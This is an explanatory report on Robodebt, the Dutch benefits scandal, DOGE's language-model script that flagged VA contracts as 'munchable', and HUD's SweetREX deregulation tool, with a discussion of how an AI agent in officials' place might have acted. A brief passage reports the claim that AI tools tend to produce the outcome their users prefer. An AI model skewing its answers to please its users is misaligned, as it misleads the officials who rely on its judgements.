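The Royal Commission blamed both officials and ministers. The preface to its report criticised how far public servants were prepared to go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The commission also found that welfare fraud was tiny, though ministers had suggested otherwise for years. Christian Porter, one of Morrison's successors, should at least have asked his department for its legal advice, the Goulburn Post reported. Stuart Robert, a later minister, defended the scheme with statistics he knew could not be right, according to a passage read out at the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

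Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice, and the commission rejected this evidence as untrue. In his *Speech to Parliament on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, he disputed the findings against him, replying that Human Services had initiated the scheme before he sponsored it in cabinet, and that government would be unworkable if ministers could not rely on their departments. That reasonably describes how ministers handle most technical questions, but it is less convincing here because he had been told in the February 2015 memo that the plan needed a change in the law.

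In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that Campbell, Morrison and two other officials had not. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the report cleared him of misleading cabinet and supported his evidence about averaging. The finding that he was not corrupt does not settle whether he should have asked what had happened to the legal problem.

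### What the machines decided

Both scandals became known as failures of automation, but people made most of the important choices.

| Decision | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule to apply | Officials chose all or nothing, and courts upheld it | Officials designed the averaging method, and ministers approved the scheme |
| Whom to check | A risk model picked individual applications; officials picked the groups of parents | Software compared reported income with averaged tax data |
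| What the person owed | Officials set the allowance at zero | An automated process inferred the debt unless the person disproved it |
| Whether to continue after complaints | Officials and ministers | Officials and ministers |

The Dutch risk model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to select cases for a manual check. The country's data protection agency found it discriminatory because one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Although the model did not set anyone's allowance at zero, it could have spread the effects of the strict rule. If its examples of incorrect applications included parents with a missing signature, it would have selected more parents like them.

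Software had a larger role in Robodebt because the false inference was part of the calculation. But the software averaged incomes as officials had designed it to, so better programming would not have made the debts lawful.

### Strict reading and guesswork in both countries

In the Netherlands, the State Advocate had offered the tax authority two readings of the benefit rules, and the authority chose the harsher one because it believed the parents were committing fraud. This was a judgement about what the rules were for and whom they should catch, so the Dutch rule came partly from intent inference. Literal compliance better describes the years after the court rulings, when officials cited the law to a minister who had wanted something milder.

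In Australia, officials seem to have guessed correctly that their ministers wanted the savings. The failure was letting this wish override the statute. The Social Security Act's method for calculating income did not allow the department to treat an annual average as proof of fortnightly earnings, so here a strict reading of the law would have protected people.

An agent that followed ministers' wishes only within the limits of the statute should therefore have refused to carry out Robodebt. The same principle would not have been enough in the Netherlands between the first court rulings and October 2019, because the country's highest administrative court had held that the harsh reading of the statute was correct.

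### An AI agent in the officials' place

Without the State Advocate's 2009 advice, an AI agent at the Dutch tax authority would have seen years of decisions that took away whole allowances and would have had no reason to think that a milder reading of the law existed. In Australia, an agent would have needed the 2014 legal advice, which belonged to a different department from the one that ran the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on this point. The same rule would help an agent, as long as it had access to the advice.

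Looking for official confirmation would have made matters worse. An agent that checked in mid-2017 whether its instructions were lawful would have found the Council of State's June 2016 ruling in the Netherlands, or the Ombudsman's April 2017 report in Australia. Each supported what that country's office was doing, and the agent could not have known that an official had misled the Ombudsman.

The files contained better evidence. For each year that Robodebt covered, Australian staff had already reviewed about 20,000 cases in which tax data and reported income differed, according to passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. An agent with those files could have averaged the annual incomes, compared the results with the fortnightly earnings staff had established, and measured how many false debts this method produced before anyone sent a letter. In the Netherlands, it could have listed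 the parents who owed their whole allowance because of a gap of a few hundred euros.

The agent would then have needed someone to tell. Dutch tax officials proposed in late 2014 to reclaim only the unpaid contribution, and Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, supported the idea. The proposal failed in 2015 because officials at Social Affairs did not want a change. Asking only the tax authority's minister for clarification would have failed in the same way. In Australia, Morrison has said that he told the two departments to work together to resolve outstanding matters. This order was also vague, since they could have resolved the legal problem by changing the law or by dropping averaging. An agent could have asked which of these he wanted, and his answer would have gone on record.

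It is doubtful that an objection would have changed anything, even with a formal duty to object. In March 2017 a specialist at the Dutch benefits department wrote a memo that set out the department's errors in one group of cases and argued for compensation. The management team did not follow the recommendation, and nobody reported the memo to the minister. An AI agent could have written a similar memo much earlier, but the same managers would have received it. People who speak up can also suffer for it. A Services Australia employee alleges that she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). An AI agent has no career to lose, but managers who dislike its objections can change its instructions to stop them.

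## The AI script that marked veterans' contracts for cancellation

In the Dutch and Australian scandals, people decided what the order meant and software applied their decision. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in March 2025, a language model did some of the interpreting. A programmer gave it a long list of criteria, and it sorted the department's contracts into those to keep and those to consider cancelling.

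The programmer worked for DOGE, which President Trump created on 20 January 2025 by renaming a technology office, the United States Digital Service. His order was titled *Establishing and Implementing the President's “Department of Government Efficiency”*. Elon Musk ran DOGE at first, and its teams inside the agencies helped choose what to cut.

### What the president ordered

Executive Order 14222 of 26 February 2025 covered most federal contracts and grants. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing the President's “Department of Government Efficiency” Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), gave each agency head 30 days to review them all and to end or change them "where appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Its aims were to reduce overall spending or to reallocate money to promote efficiency and the administration's policies. These aims can conflict. An agency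 that only wants to spend less can end a maintenance contract, but one that wants more money for patients has to consider what repairs would cost without it.

The order excluded "critical" spending but let each agency head decide what was critical. Agency heads could also exempt other contracts in writing, after consulting DOGE and the White House budget office. Doug Collins, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, therefore had a formal way to set limits. For example, a one-page exemption for medical equipment upkeep would have settled a question that the script later got wrong.

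According to The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State, DOGE told Collins to cut 10 per cent ($6.7 billion) of the department's $67 billion in contracts, the share it estimated to be waste. Because DOGE set this target from the start, a careful review that found only 3 per cent waste would have looked like a failure.

Sahil Lavingia, the programmer, joined on 17 March, 11 days before the order's deadline. He had nearly 15 years' experience in software and business but none in health care or government. He told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the script in June 2025, that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, or 3,000 a day. He thought the job was "not really possible" even with code. He finished the first version of his script on his second day, using AI to help write it.

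### How the script worked

The script sent only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages of text, to an older OpenAI model that VA already had under contract. The limit puzzled experts who examined the code for ProPublica, because OpenAI had models that could take in more than 50 times as much.

In a first pass, the model copied details such as the contract number, the supplier, the total value and who benefited from the service. If it could not find a detail, it was supposed to write "Not found". In a second pass, it reread the same few pages and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract the department should consider cancelling because it did not directly support patient care.

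The prompt's main test was how far a service was from patient care. Its wording appears in the Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's analysis, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. On its scale, Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 was "necessary consultants" whom the department could not replace with its own staff. Both were safe. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, as was any service that employees could easily take over. The prompt then listed 17 kinds of audit and inspection to spare and 23 "soft services" to cut.

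The prompt was long but left its most important terms undefined. It did not explain which consultants were "necessary", what counted as "core medical/benefits" work, or what made a contract "non-essential". It told the model to flag every contract related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) without defining the term. It also told the model to judge whether maintenance prices were "reasonable" but gave it no prices to compare them with. Another line told it to "distinguish" between medical and psychosocial support but not which to spare, so the model could have either flagged or spared a contract to counsel veterans at risk of suicide.

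The scale also had no safe level for a company that serviced a hospital's boilers, however much the hospital needed heating, because Level 1 covered only consultants. Some of the lists also overlapped. "Healthcare technology management" was munchable and the maintenance of critical medical equipment was not, yet hospitals commonly use "healthcare technology management" as the name of the department that maintains that equipment.

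### What it flagged and what VA cancelled

The script marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". Several were for internet service at VA offices. Another was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to reposition patients. The model flagged over 500 contracts because they covered work, such as call centres or basic IT support, that the prompt listed as easy for employees to take over. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

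Being flagged by the script did not automatically cancel a contract. By June 2025, ProPublica had confirmed that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including ones for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, analyzing blood samples for another research project, and providing tools to measure and improve nursing care. The true number may be much higher, because VA had not released a reliable list of its cancellations. Nobody has shown that the script led to even the confirmed cancellations, since VA was also choosing contracts to cancel in other ways.

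VA had begun cancelling contracts before Lavingia arrived. In early March the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) announced 585 cancellations after reviewing nearly 2,000 professional services contracts. Later counts by Democratic staff of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) and by VA's inspector general mix cancellations from before and after the script. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports the inspector general's findings.

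| Number | What it counts | Relation to the script |
|---|---|---|
| 585 | Cancellations that VA announced in early March 2025 | All chosen before it existed |
| More than 2,000 | Contracts marked munchable | Its output |
| At least two dozen | Munchable contracts that VA had cancelled by June 2025 | On both lists, cause unknown |
| More than 650 | Terminations that Senate staff found in public databases for 20 January to 30 May 2025 | Unknown share |
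| 435 | Terminations that the inspector general confirmed among 2,210 contract actions | Unknown share |

The 2,210 actions that the inspector general reviewed came from a separate review of terminations, not from the script's list of 2,000 contracts. A contract action can also be a single order under a larger contract. The inspector general did not count terminations that VA had reversed, which may be one reason the total is lower than the Senate staff's.

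### Where the mistakes came from

Some mistakes came from taking "direct patient care" literally. Nearly every justification that the model wrote used some form of the phrase. It classed internet service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", which is almost the prompt's own wording. This is narrowly correct because internet service is not itself patient care, but staff need it to open a patient's records or book a visit. A better test would have been how patients would be affected if the service stopped next month.

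Other mistakes arose because the prompt contained nothing about how the department worked or which contracts federal law required. The model marked a core part of VA's own purchasing system as munchable. Employees could take over a call centre only if VA had enough of them. VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and the administration aimed to cut about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 jobs. Lavingia told ProPublica that he did not want to cut contracts if this would force the department to hire people. The instructions for call centres and similar work did not include that condition, so the model followed his wording, contrary to what he later described as his intention.

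The model had no information at all about the ceiling lift contract. In the first pass it wrote "Not found" in every field. In the second it reasoned that there was no evidence of a link to essential care, assumed that the services were administrative, and called the contract munchable. The prompt protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment, so the model might well have spared the contract if it had known what the contract was for. Lavingia's prompt let the model report a missing fact, but the parts that ProPublica published gave it no way to report that it could not judge a contract. It could answer "N/A" only for contract modifications. A simple rule in the code could have sent every contract with empty fields to a person.

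The $34 million valuations were extraction errors. Sometimes the model picked up an irrelevant number from the page, and sometimes the script had given it an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were in USASpending, a public database. Someone could also have noticed the problem by adding up the column, because 1,100 contracts at $34 million each come to about $37 billion, more than half the total value of VA's contracts. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors.

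The model did not always follow clear instructions either. The prompt exempted compliance audits of medical billing, but the model flagged many audit and compliance contracts as soft services. One of its responses described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but still marked the contract munchable. The model also missed contracts that the prompt told it to flag. It found very few related to DEI, probably because contracts rarely mention such programmes in their first pages.

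ProPublica's examples show that the script made serious mistakes, but not how often. Measuring the error rate would have required experienced contracting staff to judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged contracts without seeing the model's answers. A sample of 200 would have taken a small team a few days and could have exposed the problem with internet service before anyone at VA received the list.

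### Corrections in one direction

Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt after seeing earlier results. One passage, headed as clarifications based on "past analysis errors", made three things "munchable": the lifecycle management of drugs, backup administrative roles, and extensions of renovation contracts unless they were directly tied to patient care. ProPublica found that these clarifications dealt only with cases in which the model had flagged too little.

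The list started at number 2. Lavingia did not remember why, but guessed that he had disagreed with the first item. He thought someone at DOGE had most likely looked at an earlier version's results and complained that it was not "aggressive enough".

A script like this can flag a contract that the department needs or miss one that it could do without. If its developers correct only the misses, each revision makes the model flag more contracts, including more of the necessary ones. The benefits office in the invented example had the same problem in reverse, because its auditors saw wrongful payments but not wrongful closures. At DOGE, the reviewers were looking for savings, and they did not include the hospital staff who would have recognised a ceiling lift.

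The prompt listed audits and inspections to spare, so somebody had also thought about what not to cut. But those exceptions were general categories, and the prompt did not label them as corrections of earlier mistakes. It included no clarification, for instance, that the model had been wrong about internet service.

### The defence and the time for review

Lavingia admitted that the code made mistakes. He told ProPublica he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says", and compared doing so to driving into a lake because a map app directs you there. He said he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that no contract ended without human review. Pete Kasperowicz, VA's press secretary, called the review of contracts a "commonsense precedent". He told ProPublica that senior leaders, contracting officials and the experts responsible for each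 contract all took part in "careful and methodical multilevel reviews".

This would be a good defence if the reviewers had enough time. A rough first sort can save work even if half its flags are wrong, as long as someone then identifies the wrong ones.

Most of the evidence about review time comes from the weeks before the script. On 21 February, officials were given 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, get senior managers' approval and report back, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), an account of the inspector general's report. Twenty people working without a break would have had less than 13 minutes for each action. Some offices did not finish, and the director of one procurement office told the inspectors that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. VA had a questionnaire with sensible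 questions, such as whether a contract provided care directly or required skills the department could not hire, but the deadlines left too little time to use it properly.

Staff who wanted to keep a contract also had little room to explain why. An internal email that predates the script limited them to 255 characters, or about 40 words. The burden of proof was therefore on them to show that a contract was essential. The script likewise counted missing information against the ceiling lift contract.

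It isn't known how long staff had to review the script's list. In April, VA built a database to track the reviews, which may have made the process more orderly. But between February and June, the department's leaders issued at least 47 orders to justify, end, pause or reinstate contracts. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

People also made similar mistakes without Lavingia's script. In late February, Collins announced that he was cancelling hundreds of contracts that he said paid for PowerPoint slides and meeting minutes. The senators wrote to the inspector general that the list of more than 870 contracts included suicide prevention, radiology and disability examinations. ABC News reported in *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* that VA soon began to reverse some of the cancellations. So pressure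 and ignorance of the contracts were enough to produce a bad list. The reversals show that objections could work, but according to the senators, VA made them only after someone leaked the list to Congress and the media.

Outsiders could read the script's criteria, which was an advantage over the February list. Lavingia published a version of the code in late March, with Musk's approval, so that people could see how the department was thinking about contracts. But the published code did not show how the model had classified each contract. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes how ProPublica got some of those results, along with the original code, from a source. Lavingia lost his access to VA's systems on 9 May, after speaking to a magazine about his work.

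### What inspectors and Congress found

In June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. Their questions included what formal instructions Lavingia had received and who had approved his code. These questions matter because the executive order did not mention patient care, so someone had to decide to judge waste by how far a contract was removed from the patient.

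In September 2026, the inspector general reported that the terminations generally complied with the rules for ending contracts (Heckman, 2026, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). But these were terminations "for convenience", which the government may use whenever it considers them in its interest. A contracting officer can follow every step of that procedure and still end a contract that a hospital needs.

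Mordowanec reported that officials said the terminations had "no negative impact". But Benjamin Ambrose, who had worked under a cancelled contract, said at a forum in Congress in June 2025 that nobody was left at the department to do his job. He had been responsible for fixing errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. It is unclear whether the script had flagged his contract.

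The inspectors also found that VA had given Congress badly wrong figures. The department first valued the terminated contracts at $120.9 billion, while the inspectors arrived at $1.1 billion, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. The first figure was well above the $67 billion VA had given as the value of all its contracts. VA listed one $74 million contract action at more than $21 billion. Bureaucracy Times attributes these errors to a faulty dashboard and to officials who did not know contracting terms, so the errors had a different origin from the script's $34 million errors, though they looked much alike.

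A July 2025 list put the number of contracts VA had terminated or was about to terminate at 1,667. The inspectors could confirm only 366. Most of the others were orders that had reached their normal end, including some for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. An official told the inspectors that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended". Congress's audit office found a similar case, in which DOGE had claimed $1.76 billion in savings from a military health IT contract that the government never terminated (Defense News, 2026).

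VA sent Congress a corrected list in April 2026, more than a year after the first cancellations. Until then, lawmakers could not reliably compare the script's flags with the contracts VA had ended. The inspector general's totals don't allow that comparison either, because they don't show which terminations began with a flag.

### A script that could only label

Lavingia's script classified text and was not an AI agent. The model returned a label and a sentence or two of explanation. The script could not send a supplier a termination notice or stop a payment, so at least one person had to accept a mistake before it could do harm. The case therefore cannot show how often an agent with power over contracts would have cancelled the wrong ones.

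The case is also weak evidence about whether AI systems ask when they should, because the model could not open the rest of a contract, look up a value or write to the hospital that used the lifts. An agent with the right tools could have done all three, and a current model would probably read the whole contract and copy the value correctly. Someone would still need to tell it about the hiring freeze and decide whether an internet connection counts as patient care.

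In March 2025 a senior VA official wrote to DOGE about using AI and other automation to speed up disability claims. The department received over two million claims a year and took 130 days on average to decide one. A small pilot had brought 3 per cent of recent claims below 30 days, and the official wanted to raise this to 30 per cent and then further, until only the most complex claims took more than a few days. In a blog post that Nextgov quoted in *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025), Lavingia wrote that he had hoped to work on faster claims himself, but never got approval to put anything into use that would have helped veterans. If an automated system decided claims itself, a veteran whose file came back "Not found" could lose a benefit without anyone looking at the case.

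## The AI tool that proposed federal regulations for deletion

Lavingia's script assessed contracts by their distance from patient care, a test that does not appear in the president's order. In the spring of 2025, DOGE staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) introduced another AI tool to assess regulations, the binding rules that departments make under authority from Congress. For each section of a regulation, the tool gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a statute required that section. That test does not appear in the president's orders on regulation either.

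### Two orders to cut regulations

Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025 required an agency proposing a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, unless the law prohibited this. Agency heads also had to keep the total cost of the year's new regulations, minus the savings from repeals, "significantly less than zero". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), does not limit the ten to unlawful or harmful regulations.

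*Ensuring Lawful Governance* (2025), Executive Order 14219 of 19 February, was more selective. It gave agency heads 60 days to review all their regulations with DOGE's team leads and the White House budget office, and to list those that fell into seven classes. Four classes concern legality, such as regulations that do not rest on "the best reading" of a statute, and three concern policy, such as regulations whose costs to private parties are "not outweighed by public benefits". Officials would then plan to "rescind or modify" the listed regulations, as appropriate. The order did not define "significant" costs or "undue" burdens.

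A regulation does not fall into any of the seven classes merely because no statute requires it. Congress often writes that a secretary "may" make rules on a subject, which leaves the choice to the department. A rule made under such a power is as lawful as one that Congress ordered. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but recognised that the best reading of a statute may be that it gives the agency discretion.

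Under the ten-for-one order, it is still useful to know whether a statute requires a rule. A department can repeal an optional rule through its own procedures, but only Congress can remove a duty written into a statute. The distinction therefore shows which rules a department is free to repeal, but not whether repealing them would be wise.

### From spreadsheet to draft repeal

The tool, SweetREX, is named after Christopher Sweet, who joined DOGE's team at HUD as a third-year student at the University of Chicago. Gizmodo's *DOGE Recruits College Kid to Help Rewrite Housing Regulations With AI* reported that Sweet's job was to compare HUD's regulations with the laws behind them and find rules to relax or remove. His teammate Scott Langmack had come from a property technology company, according to WIRED. The tool runs mainly on Google's Gemini model, according to a post in the Yale Journal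 on Regulation.

Most public information about the tool comes from *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, a collection of guides and slides that HUD released to Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the Trump administration. Langmack had forwarded some of the same instructions in late May and early June 2025, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. Press reports in July 2025 described a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool", which was probably the same software or an earlier version.

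The tool produced a spreadsheet with one row for each section of a regulation. A column headed "Statutorily Required" contained YES or NO, with an explanation beside it. Staff in the office responsible for the regulation then chose AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. If they agreed with a NO, the whole section was put forward for deletion and the policy review of that row ended. If they agreed with a YES, they considered deleting individual clauses in another round. EXCLUDE was for sections with procedural complications, such as a rule the department had negotiated with outside parties.

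When the department's lawyers uploaded the finished spreadsheet, the software would draft the repeal documents. These included a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites public comments, and a direct final rule, a faster route for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. DOGE also planned functions to sort the comments by argument and draft the final rule.

Staff could also ask for a substantive rewrite of a section, but the instructions allowed this only "as a last resort". The president's order had treated modifying a regulation and rescinding it as equal options.

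### What the model received

For each section, the software gave the model the statutes that the regulation cites as its legal authority. It followed the citations in the online edition of federal regulations and fetched the statutes' text from the House of Representatives' website. This was a better basis for an answer than the VA script provided, which was only the first few pages of a contract. But if a department had failed to cite a statute that required the rule, the model could answer NO because it had not seen that statute.

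It is also unclear how strictly the model interpreted "required". In one sample row in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, the stated reason for a proposed deletion is that no provision was found "implicitly necessitating" the section, so the model apparently looked for implied duties as well as explicit ones. Another sample, for a section the tool would keep, cites a provision "authorizing" something, so the model may sometimes have treated a permission as a requirement.

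The prompts presumably dealt with this, but HUD withheld them. One slide is titled "Enforcing EO 14219 through 8k+ Words of Prompt Engineering", and another, "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", is blank below its heading. The order's own list of seven classes is about 130 words long, so DOGE wrote some sixty times as many words to apply it.

HUD withheld more than 100 documents in all. WIRED reported that its reasons included "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input", and that it relied on an exemption that lets officials discuss policy candidly before they decide. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that computers "are not entitled to candor". Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer, thought much prompt-writing is deliberative, since it often takes several attempts to work through a problem. That is a reasonable argument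 for protecting abandoned drafts, but a weaker one for protecting a prompt that DOGE ran on hundreds of sections, because such a prompt works like a standing instruction to staff. Harper, who studies government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, fears HUD's approach could hide the basis of almost any policy that officials develop with AI.

### Nine criteria for seven classes

HUD released the nine criteria the tool used to judge regulations. DOGE attributed them to the president's order and *Loper Bright*, but changed some of the order's wording and added two criteria.

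| Criterion | Kind of judgement | Difference from Executive Order 14219 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Legal | Adds that the regulation "may" go beyond the statute |
| 2. Serious constitutional concerns | Legal | Adds regulations that "potentially" exceed federal power |
| 3. Unlawful delegation of legislative power | Legal | Adds fundamental policy choices that Congress did not specify |
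| 4. Major issues without clear statutory authorisation | Legal | Little change |
| 5. Costs that "appear to outweigh" public benefits | Policy | The order has no "appear" |
| 6. Harm to innovation or economic development | Policy | Drops the condition that the regulation "significantly" impedes them |
| 7. Undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprises | Policy | The order has "and" where the criterion has "or" |
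| 8. Merely repeats the statute | Drafting | Not in the order |
| 9. Race-based classifications or different treatment by race, "regardless of intent" | Legal and policy | Not in the order |

Most of these changes make it easier to flag a regulation. For example, the order's last class covers only regulations that both burden small business and impede private enterprise, but an undue burden on a large company would satisfy criterion 7.

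The four legal tests are difficult and lawyers disagree about them, but a court can eventually settle whether a regulation passes. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that a language model could not make reasoned judgements under a decision as recent and vague as *Loper Bright* (*DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*). That may underestimate current models, which can compare a rule with a statute quite well. The policy criteria raise a different problem, because no statute contains the answer. DOGE itself described criteria 5 and 7 as resting on "a high-level policy consideration".

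Criterion 5 also requires facts about costs and benefits, but the slide on the model's inputs lists only statutes. For major regulations, agencies usually publish an economic analysis that the tool could have used. Without that analysis, the model has to estimate both from the rule's wording, where costs are likely to be easier to identify than benefits. For example, a rule on smoke alarms states what landlords must install, but not how many tenants would otherwise die in fires.

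Together, Criterion 8 and the yes-or-no question can also count against a clause either for staying close to the statute, which makes it redundant, or for adding something that may not be required. The reviewer guide includes a sample from an Agriculture Department rule on sugar, with two clauses highlighted for deletion. One imposes a penalty that largely repeats the statute. The other provides that a government corporation "may assess liquidated damages". The guide does not give the tool's reasons for either deletion.

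### Deletion as the default

The instructions to HUD staff describe the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Staff who wanted to keep a section the tool had marked NO had to write about three to four sentences, ideally explaining why its subject was "essential" to the department's core mission, its legal duties or the integrity of its programmes. Staff who wanted to delete a section the tool would keep had to write only about one. The same difference applied to individual clauses.

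An office that wants to keep 50 sections the tool would delete has to write 150 to 200 sentences, compared with 50 sentences to delete 50 sections the tool would keep. Accepting 50 proposed deletions takes no writing if the staff also accept the tool's reasons. The word "essential" makes the difference even larger, since many useful rules are not essential.

There are arguments for such a default. Departments rarely repeal old rules on their own initiative, and the people who run a programme tend to think its rules are necessary. DOGE noted that many departments had missed the president's 60-day deadline. An employee who knows a rule well can also write four sentences in a few minutes, and VA staff had less space than that to defend a contract.

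But in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must justify rescinding a rule much as it must justify making one. An agency usually does not have to justify leaving a rule alone. DOGE asked for the shortest explanations for repeals, the decisions a court would expect agencies to explain most fully. Its slides promised that the tool's "evidence-backed flags" would protect departments in court. The post in the Yale Journal on Regulation is more doubtful, because agencies must explain the reasoning behind their decisions and the government is unlikely to know fully how an outside company trained its model. A department's lawyers could overcome this by working out their own reasons for each repeal, but the tool would then save much less time.

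The default may also have affected the model's answers. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that AI tools tend to produce the outcome their users prefer, so prompts written to cut regulations would lead to more proposals to cut them. This is plausible, but testing it would require the prompts and the completed spreadsheets.

### A lawful rule that no statute requires

One of DOGE's slides shows part of HUD's ethics rules for its employees. The rules bar most HUD employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning homes whose tenants receive Section 8 subsidies, a federal benefit that helps poor households pay rent. Exceptions include cases where an employee inherits a house in which a subsidised tenant already lives, or where the tenant is the employee's parent.

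The rules cite several statutes as their authority. One provides that the head of a department "may" make regulations for the conduct of its employees, and another that the president "may" do so for the whole executive branch. Others cover gifts and government ethics more generally. None appears to require HUD to stop its employees from becoming Section 8 landlords.

| Question about the rule | Answer | What follows |
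|---|---|---|
| Does a statute require it? | No | The tool marks it for deletion |
| Does a statute permit it? | Yes | HUD may keep it |
| Does it impose large costs on private companies? | No | The order's policy classes do not cover it |
| Does Executive Order 14219 apply to it? | Probably not | HUD does not have to review it |

The last answer follows from the order's exemption for "any matter pertaining to the executive branch's management of its employees". Executive Order 14192 also exempts regulations on personnel. A tool that took its question literally would propose deleting a lawful rule that the president had probably excluded from both orders. The slide shows the rule only as an example of the model's input. It does not show the tool's output, which could have been YES if the model treated a permission as enough.

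If HUD deleted the rule, an employee could buy a block of flats and collect rent that the department subsidises. A criminal statute would still bar the employee from working on matters that affect those flats, but HUD would lose a simpler safeguard that prevents the conflict of interest from arising. A reviewer who understood this could choose EXCLUDE, or choose DISAGREE and write the required sentences. A reviewer in a hurry could agree, since the tool's answer would be correct.

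The mistake would therefore be treating a correct NO as a reason to delete. DOGE's staff seem to have inferred that the president wanted as few regulations as possible, a fair guess given that his order calls for "the deconstruction of the overbearing and burdensome administrative state". They built this guess into the tool's default, so the tool combined a literal question with their inference about what the president wanted.

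Confusing "not required" with "unlawful" became riskier in October 2025. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, encouraged agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without inviting public comment. He also promised to review such repeals within 14 days instead of the usual maximum of 120 (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*). The landlord rule would not qualify, but an official who took a NO to mean that the rule was unlawful could try to repeal it this way, and nobody outside HUD could object before the repeal.

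### Half of all regulations

In a presentation dated 1 July 2025, which The Washington Post obtained, DOGE claimed that the tool had found that about 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations "can be deleted". Each agency was to spend less than four weeks on its list and finish by 1 September, and DOGE would then combine the lists into a "delete list" of half of all regulations, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. The goal was to eliminate that half by January 2026, which would have meant almost 500 repeals a day. According to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*, a White House spokesperson said only that the administration was exploring "all options".

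DOGE also claimed that the tool had completed "decisions on" 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, according to the slide that The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* quotes from the Post. These sections are best understood as reviewed, since a decision could be to keep a section, and HUD would have had to issue rules to repeal any of them. Three HUD employees said that the department had used the tool to review hundreds of lines or more, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* nevertheless treated the tool's work as deletion.

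DOGE's estimates of time saved are just as hard to verify. One slide in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* puts the legal work on an average section at 30 hours without AI and 1.2 hours with it. The 30 hours include 10 for analysing and answering over 100,000 public comments. Even if a regulation had 20 sections and each took 10 hours, the lawyers would have about seven seconds for each comment. The former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted quickly. If DOGE underestimated how long people take, the tool could save more time than DOGE claimed. But the estimate suggests that DOGE did not know what the work involves, so its figure of 12 minutes for handling the comments with AI is hard to believe.

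### Who made the decisions

DOGE answers critics on several slides with the line "Agency Policy and Legal Teams Make All The Decisions". A HUD spokesperson similarly said that the tool was not intended to replace "the judgement, discretion and expertise of staff", according to The Daily Beast.

The workflow gives this considerable support. Staff could reject any recommendation, the spreadsheet had columns for the policy office and its lawyers to sign off on each section, and lawyers would edit the drafts before sending them to the White House. Employees also caught mistakes. One told the Post that the AI had wrongly described some language as outside the statute. HUD's reviewers also apparently spent weeks or months on the spreadsheets, compared with hours for VA's contracting staff.

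However, the sign-off columns were only for the staff's own use. According to the reviewer guide, the AI application "does not refer to these", so it could draft a repeal even if the lawyers' column was empty. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the tool, describes human oversight as left to the agency's discretion. The slides also list research into what statutes require as "automated". An employee who relied on that research would formally make the decision but have no independent way to notice a missing statute.

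### What has been repealed

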